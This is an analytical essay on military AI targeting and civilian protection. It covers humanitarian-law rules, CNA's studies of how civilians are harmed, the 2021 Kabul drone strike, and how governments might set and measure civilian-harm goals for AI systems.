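# Designing military AI to protect civilians when its future capabilities are uncertain

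## How a strike is decided and what the law asks

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance data, to propose and rank targets and, in some weapons, to attack without a further human decision. In 2017 the US Department of Defense launched Project Maven to have software analyse more surveillance video than its staff could watch. Journalists have since reported AI-assisted targeting in the war between Russia and Ukraine and by Israel in Gaza. Supporters expect these systems to spare civilians by hitting the right target more often. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) contrast that hope with the reporting from Gaza, where software that produced targets in large numbers seems to have contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm.

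Civilian protection depends heavily on what governments ask designers to build. When a government orders a system, it can set a protection goal, meaning a stated level of civilian harm that the system or a campaign must stay below. It can also leave civilian protection to the operators and lawyers who come later. Setting the goal is hard because nobody knows quite what the software will be able to do in a few years, or how people will use it. This section describes who decides what in a strike, in which order, and what the law requires of them.

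### One building, two strikes

Military doctrines divide the targeting process into different phases. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: commanders set the goals, staff find targets and choose the means of attack, a force carries out the attack, and analysts assess what it achieved. The US manual, *JP 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), has a separate phase for the commander's decision, before mission planning and execution. In practice, the phases overlap, and work can return to an earlier phase.

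*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes an invented case in which an advanced military is watching a town across the border that its enemy has used to launch attacks. Over a month, the military's software has compared satellite images and flagged twelve sites with unusual activity. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go.

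Suppose first that, unlike in the story, nobody is in a hurry. The objective is to stop the attacks from the town. AI contributes little to setting objectives. Blanchard and Bruun think this use is still mostly an aspiration, though wargames may influence a commander's thinking. Next, analysts have to establish what the building is for and who goes in. Software already does much of this work. It can flag a change in an image, translate an intercepted message, or nominate a person because his daily movements correlate with those of existing suspects.

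Once the staff believe they have a military target, they produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm the strike will cause. If they have days to plan, they can watch the target at different hours, look for a time when fewer people are near it, and check it against a no-strike list of protected places. Some commentators think AI could make the estimate more accurate, for instance by mapping the critical infrastructure nearby. One US start-up has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition, supposedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law.

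Someone then approves or rejects the strike. The rank required may depend on a casualty ceiling, which is the highest number of expected civilian deaths a commander may accept without asking higher authority. During the strike, software may track the target or report its location. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile-phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, using software if they have it.

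Airwars describes a faster version of this decision. A phone enters the area around the building and sends a text in a regional dialect. The duty translator is away, so software translates the message. The translation includes the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency protocol, and the software matches the phone to a thirty-year-old man named Christo. Another program scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army, and classes anyone who scores seven or above as a member. Christo scores seven. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes some social-media posts, six calls to enemy soldiers in two weeks and three journeys near an enemy base. The analyst skips the rest and confirms the classification. Command sends a drone, and its software identifies four people loading what look like large crates. The analyst urges a strike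 before the trucks leave.

American doctrine calls this dynamic targeting, as opposed to deliberate targeting. An older edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* introduced these terms to replace "immediate" and "planned". The steps of dynamic targeting are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and all of them fall inside the phase that a planned strike reserves for execution. In a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), a targeting doctrine that the alliance has since replaced, Italy took the view that forces make positive identification during execution only in dynamic targeting, at the "fix" step. They therefore confirm what the target is when the mission is already under way.

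The staff must answer the same questions as when they plan a strike slowly, but they can easily skimp on the forecast of civilian harm. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes cases in Afghanistan where the first air strike was ineffective and the second, because its estimate of civilian harm was inadequate, hit people who had come to help the wounded. Lewis and Ilachinski work at CNA, a research organisation that has studied civilian harm for the US military since the Iraq war.

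Airwars arranged the circumstances in its story to favor a bad outcome. The translator is out, the score is exactly at the threshold, and there is very little time to decide. The story is meant as a warning and doesn't show how often real strikes go this way. However, Airwars maintains that advanced militaries already use the technologies in it, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

### Software that advises, weapons that attack

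Every computer system in Christo's case is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes, ranks or checks targets for the people who decide. Such a system may describe a situation, forecast what will happen or recommend an action, and it can be used in any phase. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It is used only in the execution phase. It need not contain AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons.

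An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it. When decision-support software makes the same mistake, a person still has to believe the output and act on it before anyone is harmed. Designers of autonomous weapons have therefore worked on setting limits in advance on target types, area and duration, and on ways for a supervisor to intervene. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun argue for protecting the user's ability to challenge, correct or ignore the output.

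Whether a system supports a human decision or acts as an autonomous weapon can depend on its settings. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages on its own. Blanchard and Bruun also describe how a decision-support system can in effect become an autonomous weapon when operators approve its recommendations passively and quickly. Their example is Israel's Habsora, or "Gospel", where humans formally authorise each strike but the system reportedly minimises the gap between recommendation and attack. A buyer therefore can't learn much from the label "decision support" about how much deciding people will do. The buyer would need to know how long operators have to decide, what other information they can see, and what happens to an analyst who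 rejects a recommendation.

### Three rules and a presumption

International humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, sets three main rules for attackers. States wrote them down in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but largely the same rules apply as customary law in both civil wars and wars between states, as the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains.

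Article 48 contains the rule of distinction. The parties must at all times tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct operations only against the military ones. An object qualifies as a military objective, under Article 52(2), only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. Doubt has its own provisions. Where it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat the person as one. Article 52(3) does something similar for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school: in case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. (Whether a *disused* community centre is still normally dedicated to civilian purposes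 is the sort of question three minutes will not settle.)

Article 50(1) sets no probability at which doubt ends. A program that classifies people by score needs a cut-off, so somebody in Christo's story chose seven, presumably long before the trucks arrived. That choice determined how much uncertainty the army would accept when its software classed any resident of the town as an enemy soldier. The analyst may overrule the classification if there is time. Unless somebody has checked what share of people with a score of seven really were soldiers, nobody knows how much doubt that score represents.

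If the target is military, the attack must also be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) classes as indiscriminate, and so forbids, any attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack is judged by what commanders expected on the information reasonably available to them, not in hindsight. There is no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of some twenty experts, cites several authorities who concede that the two are unlike things. Some cases are easy, such as the shelling of a football tournament that a UN tribunal considered in the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. A significant number of soldiers stood in a crowd of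 about 200 that included many children, and the majority held that the attacker would clearly have expected excessive harm.

In hard cases, whether an attack is proportionate depends partly on what is counted. Several states, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, count the advantage from an attack as a whole, whereas the prosecutors in the Galić case weighed each shelling and sniping incident separately. A program said to compute proportionality would have to use one of these disputed methods, and would also have to measure military advantage and a child's life on one scale.

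Article 57 of the Protocol covers precautions, the last and most practical of the three. It begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, and refrain if they expect the harm to be excessive. An attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Civilians who may be affected must get effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Under Article 57(3), an attacker who can choose between several objectives for a similar military advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least. According to a roundtable paper from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021), the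 duty usually continues up to the attack and sometimes during it.

### Lawful and least harmful

An army can obey every one of these rules and still expect to kill civilians. The foreword to Gisel's report describes such harm as potentially "lawful – albeit regrettable" if the attacker took all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise it and did not expect it to be excessive. If either condition is not met, the harm is unlawful. For example, a commander may not launch a strike that kills two civilians if waiting an hour would have spared them without any military disadvantage.

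But waiting often has a downside. If the estimate for the community centre is two civilian deaths, no less harmful means of attack is available, and the trucks will be gone by evening, two commanders could lawfully make different decisions. One might judge that two deaths are not excessive, given what the crates would do at the front, and strike. Another might be under a standing order to accept no expected civilian deaths for a target of this kind, and let the trucks go.

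A second gap in the law's protection is that it excuses honest mistakes. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but an attacker who has done that can still be wrong about who is in the building. Queguiner, a lawyer who has written on precautions, regards them as clear standards of conduct and explains their flexible wording as an acknowledgement that mistakes are inevitable. A reasonable error does the people inside as much harm as an unreasonable one, yet designers who aim only to keep a system's users within the law have no reason to reduce the errors it excuses.

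Militaries fill some of the gap with policy. In a reservation to the same 2016 NATO doctrine, Germany insisted that attacking something on the no-strike list does not always violate the law, because the alliance may have listed it for policy reasons alone. Germany was guarding against legal exposure, but its point also implies that the list protects places the law would let a commander hit. In Afghanistan, the international force told its leaders in 2009 to limit air strikes on residential compounds, and changed its checkpoint procedures and much else. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year. CNA helped design those changes and did some of the measuring, so the figure deserves a little caution, though a decline is plausible. Several of the experts in Gisel's report thought policies might protect civilians more effectively than the law alone.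 Others replied that a government can withdraw a policy whenever it likes, but cannot withdraw the principle of proportionality.

### The second duty

Lewis and Ilachinski distinguish between a negative responsibility in humanitarian law, not to direct attacks on civilians, and an affirmative one, to take all feasible precautions to protect them. These duties only loosely match the three rules, since proportionality seems like a prohibition but nobody can obey it without first forecasting the harm. Years of treaty talks on autonomous weapons have focused mainly on whether machines would attack indiscriminately, which concerns the first duty. The second calls for different engineering, in the form of protective functions, which are parts of a system whose only job is to detect civilians or protected sites and to issue a warning or delay or block the attack. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest software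 that raises an alert when extra people appear near a target, when the scene no longer matches the images used for the damage estimate, or when a red cross is visible on a roof.

They also reported in 2022 that they saw no military seeking to field capabilities to reduce civilian harm. Militaries bought even precision-guided weapons to hit targets more effectively, and precision does not protect civilians whom the attacker has mistaken for the target.

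The law also does not clearly assign this job to anyone. Article 57(2) binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the IIHL paper places the duty on people with both the authority and the practical capability to take the precaution. The engineer who set Christo's threshold at seven had the capability but did not plan an attack, while the commander had the authority but could hardly have added a civilian detector to the drone that afternoon. Which precautions are feasible depends on the equipment available, so a force that never bought such a detector may have a lesser legal duty during an attack than one that did.

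One provision, Article 36, does apply during development. It obliges states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review largely concerns the first duty. A system with no protective function could probably pass if a careful commander could use it lawfully. Assaad and Dorsey think that Gospel and Lavender, another system that Israel reportedly used to select targets in Gaza, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria, because the problem was how the military used them. States have not settled whether decision-support software needs such a review, though the ICRC argues that it does when it influences how forces use their weapons. A system's use can also change. Operators turned Maven from a tool for analysing video into one for targeting, which a review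 of the original tool would not have covered.

Assaad and Dorsey want designers to identify the legal obligations at the planning stage, before anyone has drawn up an architecture. They also doubt that safeguards for proportionality can be built into software. That doubt is reasonable for software that weighs civilian lives against military advantage, but it applies much less to a program that spots a red cross or counts the people near a truck, because the program leaves that judgment to whoever already makes it. Contractors build what the specification requires, so somebody has to include the detector in it, along with a limit on how often it may miss. Neither Article 36 nor Article 57 assigns that task to anyone.

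## How civilians come to be harmed

Anyone writing civilian protection into a specification first needs to know how civilians usually come to be harmed. Between 2006 and 2008, US and allied forces in Afghanistan took steps to reduce civilian harm, but the number of incidents kept rising. Lewis and Ilachinski blame commanders' wrong assumption that civilians died from collateral damage, because they happened to be near a real military target. In about half the incidents, however, the force had attacked civilians it misidentified as the enemy. A rule about how near a house a bomb may fall does little to prevent misidentification.

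### Two thousand incidents

The finding comes from a long series of studies at CNA. Its analysts began with friendly fire, which caused a significant share of US casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. They reconstructed incidents from military test events in detail and compared them to find recurring causes. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, they applied the method to real cases, using investigation reports, press reports and digital data from weapons and communications links. In one case, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked a place where there were both civilians and friendly troops. This suggested that the method would work for civilian harm too.

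CNA went on to study shootings at checkpoints in Iraq, then operations of every kind in Afghanistan, and later the fighting in Mosul, Raqqa, Somalia and Yemen. By 2022 it had studied about 2,000 incidents. In Afghanistan the analysts relied on operational records, and added published reports and information from civil society groups where they could get it. The international force there had begun logging incidents in late 2008 to counter outside allegations. CNA's staff periodically reviewed and corrected the log.

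An attacker's own files are a flawed source for this purpose. According to WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*, the New York Times obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon reports on civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, and found hundreds of deaths that were not in them. Gaps like that could make CNA's figure too high or too low. If troops kill a farmer and record him as a fighter, and nobody contests it, the incident never appears as civilian harm, so the files understate misidentification. But the files may also leave out families who died under a collapsed building and were never seen on camera, which would understate collateral damage.

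Lewis and Ilachinski do not give the count behind "about half", so the figure is best treated as rough. It is a share of incidents in Afghanistan, not of deaths or of all 2,000 cases. Even a third would have shown that the commanders were working on the wrong problem.

### What goes wrong

One of the two kinds of misidentification is misperception, in which civilians look or behave like a threat. Drivers approaching military checkpoints often failed to slow down because they couldn't make out a waving soldier through the dust. Troops also warned them with green lasers, which drivers took to mean go. In Afghanistan, forces stopped firing warning shots after a few had harmed civilians, but total harm rose because drivers had lost one of their only warnings. Sometimes a misperception is easy to correct. One helicopter crew suspected that two people digging in a road were burying a bomb. The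 crew had no urgent need to fire, so it moved to a different angle and saw that the two people were children.

A misassociation occurs when a force has information about a real military target but attaches it to civilians. Drone operators may follow a vehicle carrying fighters, then unknowingly switch to a civilian car without anyone asking whether it is the same vehicle. The mistake also happens at handovers, when one crew passes on a target and the next crew picks out somebody else.

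In either case, a precise weapon cannot correct the choice of aim point. It is more likely than an imprecise one to kill the people wrongly targeted, though it may spare their neighbours.

Commanders foresee some collateral damage and accept it as proportionate, but in most of the cases CNA reviewed, nobody had expected it when deciding to attack. Often the staff had missed people in the collateral damage estimate. Civilians may be indoors, where sensors do not pick them up. The standard estimates use a statistical model of where people usually are, but war disrupts routines. In areas of heavy fighting, families have hidden in buildings that forces believed were empty. Lewis and Ilachinski add that militaries do not refine these models with the results of actual strikes, so a model that always undercounts civilians could stay in use for years.

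Other civilians arrive after the estimate is made. The estimate describes a single moment, and the strike may come days or weeks later. People also walk or drive into the area in the last seconds before a strike, which was one of the leading causes of harm in recent US operations. Drone operators often zoom in just before they fire, which makes it harder to see people entering the area. In Afghanistan, crews learned to switch to a wider view before firing.

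The remaining cases come from the weapon, which may miss, damage a neighbouring building more than planned, or set off a second explosion. Normal procedure can add to the risk. Artillery crews protect friendly troops by firing their first rounds on the far side of the target from them, then adjusting back towards it. That makes sense on an empty battlefield, but in a town those first rounds may land in an area that nobody has checked for civilians.

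### Four alerts

Lewis and Ilachinski recommend starting with four protective functions, all of which use techniques that already existed in 2022. These functions only partly cover the causes of harm.

| Cause of harm | Alert that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Misperception | Protected symbol, if the site displays one |
| Misassociation | Swapped target |
| Civilians missed in the estimate | Change since the estimate, if there are visible signs of them |
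| Civilians arriving late | New arrivals; change since the estimate |
| Weapon effects beyond those planned | None |
| Harm foreseen and accepted | None |

The biggest gap in protection is misperception. Image recognition may be able to establish that a car is the same one seen an hour earlier, but establishing that a man digging by a road is mending a ditch is much harder. An alert that compares two pictures for changes will also miss a family that was already in the cellar when the first was taken and stays there, because the pictures will match.

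The symbol alert is the simplest of the four, and Australian forces have tried it in field experiments. Lewis and Ilachinski say the trials showed that it was useful, but they give no detection rates. According to a 2023 summary by CNA, operators miss these symbols because modern battlefield sensors mostly work in infrared, where a red cross does not stand out by its colour. A detector fed the same infrared picture would presumably miss them too, so a buyer would have to ask for a colour camera along with the software. Even a clear symbol does not prove that a site is protected, since the enemy may be misusing it. Lewis and Ilachinski therefore propose a warning to the operator or the chain of command.

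Many civilian sites have no symbol that a camera could detect, but relief organisations already report the locations of their sites to the warring parties, often by email. In Syria, a UN office passed these reports on without checking them, and militaries have cited errors in such lists as a reason to distrust them. CNA describes a planned replacement, the Human Security Information System, which would let organisations update their own entries, keep a record that nobody can secretly alter, and send the data directly to military systems. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was leading its development, but the US government shut the agency down in 2025.

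Militaries could connect relief organisations directly to their AI surveillance systems. A hospital would submit its position with a digital credential. Software would compare the entry with satellite images, intercepted calls and public photographs, then confirm to the hospital that the military had received and checked it. This would be faster than having an analyst verify each email, and the confirmation would make it harder for an army to claim later that it had not known the hospital was there. Relief organisations have good reason to hesitate, because some armed groups attack aid workers on purpose and could use a list of clinics to choose targets. Organisations that depend on being neutral may also not want to give information to one side's intelligence system. Militaries would worry about false entries and about opening a new way into their networks.

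### Before and after the strike

The four alerts work shortly before a weapon hits. Lewis and Ilachinski think armies prevent more harm if they attend to civilians throughout a campaign, an approach the two researchers call the civilian protection life cycle. The cycle begins with the mission, when leaders decide what equipment and authority a force will have, and continues through planning and execution. After a strike, the force assesses whom it harmed, responds with medical care, apology or compensation, and learns from the case. Some lessons are applied immediately in the current operation, while others change doctrine, training and equipment across the military. Much of this requires no software. For instance, moving a checkpoint away from a bend gives drivers and soldiers more time to react.

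To find uses for AI in the cycle, Lewis and Ilachinski drew up a grid of 26 protective actions and 33 kinds of AI application, and marked every pair that looked useful. The average action received about seven marks, which they take as evidence of a "vast heretofore largely untapped reservoir" of possibilities. But they acknowledge that they filled in the grid by their own judgement, and it doesn't always match their text. They describe the search for tactical alternatives as too open-ended for AI, yet they marked eleven applications for it. They also report 43 marks for the execution stage in the text, but their table has 35. The grid is best read as a list of ideas. The case for the four alerts is stronger, because they address errors that CNA had found in real incidents.

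### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Lewis and Ilachinski end by asking whether AI could have prevented a US drone strike in Kabul that killed three men and seven children. The United States was evacuating people through the airport, where a suicide bombing three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. The military believed it was stopping another bomber. But the car, its driver and its contents posed no risk to US forces, according to the Pentagon's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS [civilian casualties] in Afghanistan* (2021), a summary of the Air Force Inspector General's findings.

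General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, gave a timeline of the strike at a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before it, his forces received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, and a white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly. Up to six drones were watching a compound that planners from the local branch of Islamic State were thought to be using. At 8:52 in the morning, a white Corolla stopped there and the men in it collected a bag. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US-based aid organisation called Nutrition and Education International, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. The military followed his car for eight hours.

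The first error was the choice of car, a Corolla, which is common on Afghan roads (The Intercept, 2021). Lewis and Ilachinski class the mistake as misidentification by appearance and behaviour, although by their definitions it could also be a misassociation, since the team attached reports about a suspected bomber's car to somebody else's. A swapped-target alert would not have caught it. When asked whether his forces had confused two vehicles, McKenzie said they had picked this one because of where it stopped and had tracked it all day. With no swap to detect, the alert would have correctly stayed silent, and the team might have taken the silence as reassurance.

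The team then interpreted what Ahmadi did. At 9:35 he reached a compound that, McKenzie said, "we now know" included his employer's office. Later that morning three men unloaded bags and jugs there, at about the time intelligence came in that an Islamic State leader was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon the team watched men load the boot with items it took to be explosives. The Inspector General found that people had read new evidence as support for what they already believed. This is confirmation bias, and none of the four alerts addresses it.

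Location data from relief organisations might have helped. If the aid office had been in a database that the team consulted, a warning could have appeared more than seven hours before the strike. Lewis and Ilachinski similarly note that the military counted visits to suspected enemy locations against a person, but had no process for counting visits to civilian ones in his favour. Knowing that Ahmadi had stopped at an aid office would not have cleared him, because he had also stopped at the suspect compound, but it would have given someone a reason to doubt that he was carrying explosives. This was probably the best chance that day to avoid the mistake. McKenzie said both that the strike was not rushed and that there had been no time to study the target's pattern of life, but looking up an address takes only seconds.

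The last error before the Kabul strike was miscounting the people at the site. Ahmadi backed into a courtyard at 4:51 p.m., and the missile hit at 4:53. The team reported two men. When it reviewed the footage after reports of civilian deaths, it found a few partly hidden forms, visible only briefly. *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* (Kaufman and Liebermann) reports that there was evidence of children at the site two minutes before launch. The Inspector General thought analysts could easily have missed the child on the video, according to The Washington Times (2021).

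An alert for new arrivals is designed for this situation. Lewis and Ilachinski say it may have given the team more time to examine the scene. But software would have had to find the children in the same footage, and Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes that the lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake. If the arrivals alert had gone off, the team would still have believed there was a bomb three kilometres from a crowded airport. The team might have waited, or it might have decided that the children's deaths were proportionate. The change alert would have been of little use, because nobody knew in advance which courtyard the car would enter. Neither McKenzie nor the Pentagon's summary mentions any protected symbols.

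The weapon itself worked. The crew used a single Hellfire missile, set to explode inside the car to limit harm to anyone else. The fireball was much larger than expected, and the team thought it was a second explosion, which seemed to confirm that there had been a bomb. The most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Truthout, citing military files obtained by the New York Times, reports that within minutes analysts warned of possible civilian deaths, and within three hours they believed that at least three children had died. Officials initially said they had no indications of civilian deaths. Central Command acknowledged the possibility about six hours after the strike, but defended the choice of target until 17 September. An alert after the strike could not have saved anyone, and the failure belongs to the assessment stage of the life cycle.

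The Inspector General, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war. He described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, in a briefing covered by Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). He recommended measures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike. Only the review comes close to any of the four alerts. Said also warned against generalising from a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this, arguing that his own account raises doubts about the drone programme's basic methods. Outsiders cannot easily judge because his full report is classified. The New York Times obtained 66 redacted pages of Central Command's separate investigation,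 but only after a lawsuit, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

### Software since 2022

The Pentagon has since shown some interest in such capabilities. According to Lawfare, its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 included instructions to use AI tools to reduce risk, and the Pentagon hired about 166 people to work on civilian harm.

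Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a 2025 demonstration by Palantir, a supplier to Project Maven. Palantir's "collateral concern check" searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and other places on the no-strike list or in other data the customer adds. A search of the no-strike list around Ahmadi's courtyard would probably have found nothing. Another Palantir application, which the US Air Force uses, has optional AI that detects civilians, including people passing through, and an officer confirms or rejects each detection. This is close to the alert for new arrivals. However, the claims come from Palantir's own engineers, and the article doesn't report how many civilians the software misses or whether it has changed the outcome of any strike. The customer also sets the search radius, picks the additional data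 and decides how often to run the check, so the protection civilians get from the same product could vary widely between armies.

The magazine also reports that the Trump administration has tried to close the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, but cannot do so unless Congress changes the law. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, welcomes the new tools for conflicts like that one but considers them irrelevant to a war with China. He expects such a war to involve thousands of targets a day and thinks the most valuable ones would be in bunkers far from civilians. A defence official told the magazine that that pace would put civilians at much higher risk, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course into civilian areas.

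CNA's 2,000 incidents cannot settle this argument because they come largely from counterinsurgency and campaigns against armed groups. At the Pentagon's request, CNA also studied larger wars in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024). In such a war, few teams could follow a single car for eight hours. If the official is right about jamming, more of the harm would come from weapons that miss, and none of the four alerts was designed for that.

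## Setting a protection goal and measuring it

A protection goal sets a limit on civilian harm, for example by requiring a campaign to kill or injure fewer than 20 civilians. An army could order all four of the alerts that Lewis and Ilachinski recommend without setting such a limit. The goal must also specify who qualifies as a civilian, which strikes and months it covers, and who counts the casualties. Armies already use two similar-looking standards, the casualty ceiling and the legal ban on excessive harm, but a force can satisfy both in every strike and still miss any reasonable protection goal.

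### Goal, ceiling and legal test

American forces called their casualty ceiling the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), staff compared each strike's estimated civilian casualties with the ceiling in their rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may fire. If the estimate was higher, the Secretary of Defense or the president decided whether to strike, unless they had delegated the decision. The ceiling did not limit the number of strikes.

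Suppose the ceiling is five civilian deaths per strike and a force carries out 100 strikes, each expected to kill four civilians. None of them needs higher approval. Each may also be lawful, because the law requires weighing the harm from an attack against the advantage from that attack, and does not require adding up the harm across the campaign. The expected toll is 400 deaths. A goal of fewer than 20 deaths would have required the force to reconsider before the fifth strike. A single strike expected to kill six civilians would exceed the ceiling but could still fit within the goal.

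The Pentagon has since told Defense Daily, a trade publication, that a later, classified edition of the method eliminated these ceilings. It called the change a lesson from the war against Islamic State. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the ceilings in Defense Daily. She argued that without some such number, nothing forces leaders to discuss, before they enter a war, which civilian casualties they would accept. Her argument supports a protection goal at least as well, since a goal makes leaders discuss the whole campaign.

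The duty to take precautions applies to every strike, even when a force is well below its goal. But a commander could misread a goal of fewer than 20 civilian deaths as permission to cause 19.

A protection goal also covers avoidable harm that the law on individual attacks allows. Margulies gives the example of planners who have only low-resolution video because their army mismanaged its supplies. They break no rule if a reasonable commander would have found the video adequate, and they can't fix the supply chain while planning a strike. Margulies argues that states already have a legal duty to deal with such failings, and suggests that they set benchmarks and try to preserve or restore their own best past performance.

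### What to count

In a hypothetical example, Force A often attacks the wrong people, usually one or two at a time, while Force B rarely does but knowingly hits a few crowded sites.

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 200 | 200 |
| Civilian deaths | 20 | 60 |
| Strikes that harmed civilians | 10 (5%) | 4 (2%) |
| Strikes on misidentified civilians | 8 (4%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Civilian deaths forecast | 5 | 58 |
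| Strikes with every check completed | 180 (90%) | 200 (100%) |

Force B causes three times as many deaths but does better on every other measure. A government that stated its goal using any of those other measures would have preferred Force B.

Total civilian deaths come closest to measuring what civilians suffer, though a goal should include injuries as well. The total also leaves out people who die later because a strike cut off their water or electricity, an effect that Lewis and Ilachinski say militaries often fail to consider. The total is also a poor requirement for a software supplier, who has no say in how many strikes leaders order.

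CNA calculates the harm rate by dividing the number of strikes that harmed civilians by the total number of strikes. The rate can show that operations are becoming more dangerous to civilians even when the number of operations changes from month to month. But it counts a strike that breaks one man's arm the same as one that kills 80 people. The rate also depends on the terrain, the type of operation and whether the enemy deliberately endangers civilians, so Lewis and Ilachinski caution that a rise does not necessarily reflect badly on the force.

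The share of strikes on misidentified civilians is probably the most useful figure for designers, because it measures an error their system can make or prevent. But it leaves out nearly all of B's deaths, and it is hard to obtain because someone has to find out who the dead were.

Calibration is the agreement between forecasts and results. Force B's forecasts were almost perfect, which shows only that its commanders knew how many civilian deaths to expect. Force A's were four times too low, so even a conscientious commander there would have weighed the wrong number of deaths against the military advantage. Forecasts can also be well calibrated on average but useless for judging individual strikes. If staff in Force A had estimated 0.1 deaths for every strike, the total would have been right, but nobody could have told a dangerous strike from a safe one.

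Completed checks are the easiest to count, because the figure is available at once, without an investigation. Margulies wants benchmarks to focus on best practices, with numbers as one index of performance. That makes sense for an army that can't yet count its victims reliably, but somebody still has to find out whether a practice works. Every unit in Afghanistan could have certified that it had stopped firing warning shots, even though stopping made things worse.

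A government would do best to define its goal for a campaign by the number of civilians killed and injured, and to give the supplier limits on how many civilians the system misidentifies or overlooks. It can then monitor the rate of harmful strikes each month as a warning sign. Checks are worth recording, but they don't measure harm, so they cannot be the goal.

### Afghanistan, 2008 to 2011

The international force in Afghanistan tried to manage civilian harm with figures of this kind. In late 2008 it began a spreadsheet that logged the date, time and place of each incident, the unit, the type of operation and the number of civilians harmed. In 2009 the force put more resources into the log and used CNA's analysis of the incidents to revise its rules on air strikes and checkpoints. Harm kept falling after the 20 percent fall in the first year. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, harm per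 operation also fell where CNA could measure it.

The log also exposed a gap in the 2009 directive on residential compounds. Incidents from 2009 and 2010 showed that crews took more care over compounds but still struck gatherings of people in the open. Other crews fired in self-defence and continued after the danger had passed, without the approval that an offensive strike required. The force issued clearer guidance on both problems, and Lewis and Ilachinski report less harm from air strikes as a result. A count of completed checks could easily have missed the first problem, because the crews were following the rule about compounds.

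In January 2011, CNA noticed that harm rates were rising for several types of operation. It alerted the headquarters, which quickly changed how it operated, and both the rates and the numbers came back down. A US executive order later made this kind of monitoring national policy.

All of this evidence compares the same force before and after a change, with no similar unchanged force for comparison. The enemy may have changed its tactics during that first year, or the fighting may have moved to emptier districts. The correction in 2011 is even weaker evidence, because an unusually bad month is usually followed by a more ordinary one, whether or not anyone steps in. On the other hand, the force was putting more effort into its records in 2009, which should have raised recorded harm, so the real fall may have been larger than 20 percent.

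The force could have learned more by introducing the checkpoint guidance in some provinces a few months before the others. Lewis and Ilachinski mention neither such a trial nor a numerical goal. Under the directive, leaders were to "scrutinize and limit" certain strikes, but it did not specify how much harm would be too much. The 20 percent figure is encouraging, and the changes probably contributed to it, but nobody could say whether it was enough.

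### How staff make the estimate

The log recorded harm after it happened. Before a strike, commanders rely on a collateral damage estimate, and the 2015 manual shows how American staff made one. The current edition is classified, but a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still lists the same series of manuals and a casualty worksheet, so the basic procedure is probably still in use.

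The procedure has five levels. The analyst starts by drawing a hazard area around the target and looking for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level and tries to shrink the area by planning for a different weapon or a different way of using it. In most cases, only if civilian objects are still inside the area after the fourth level does anyone calculate a number of casualties:

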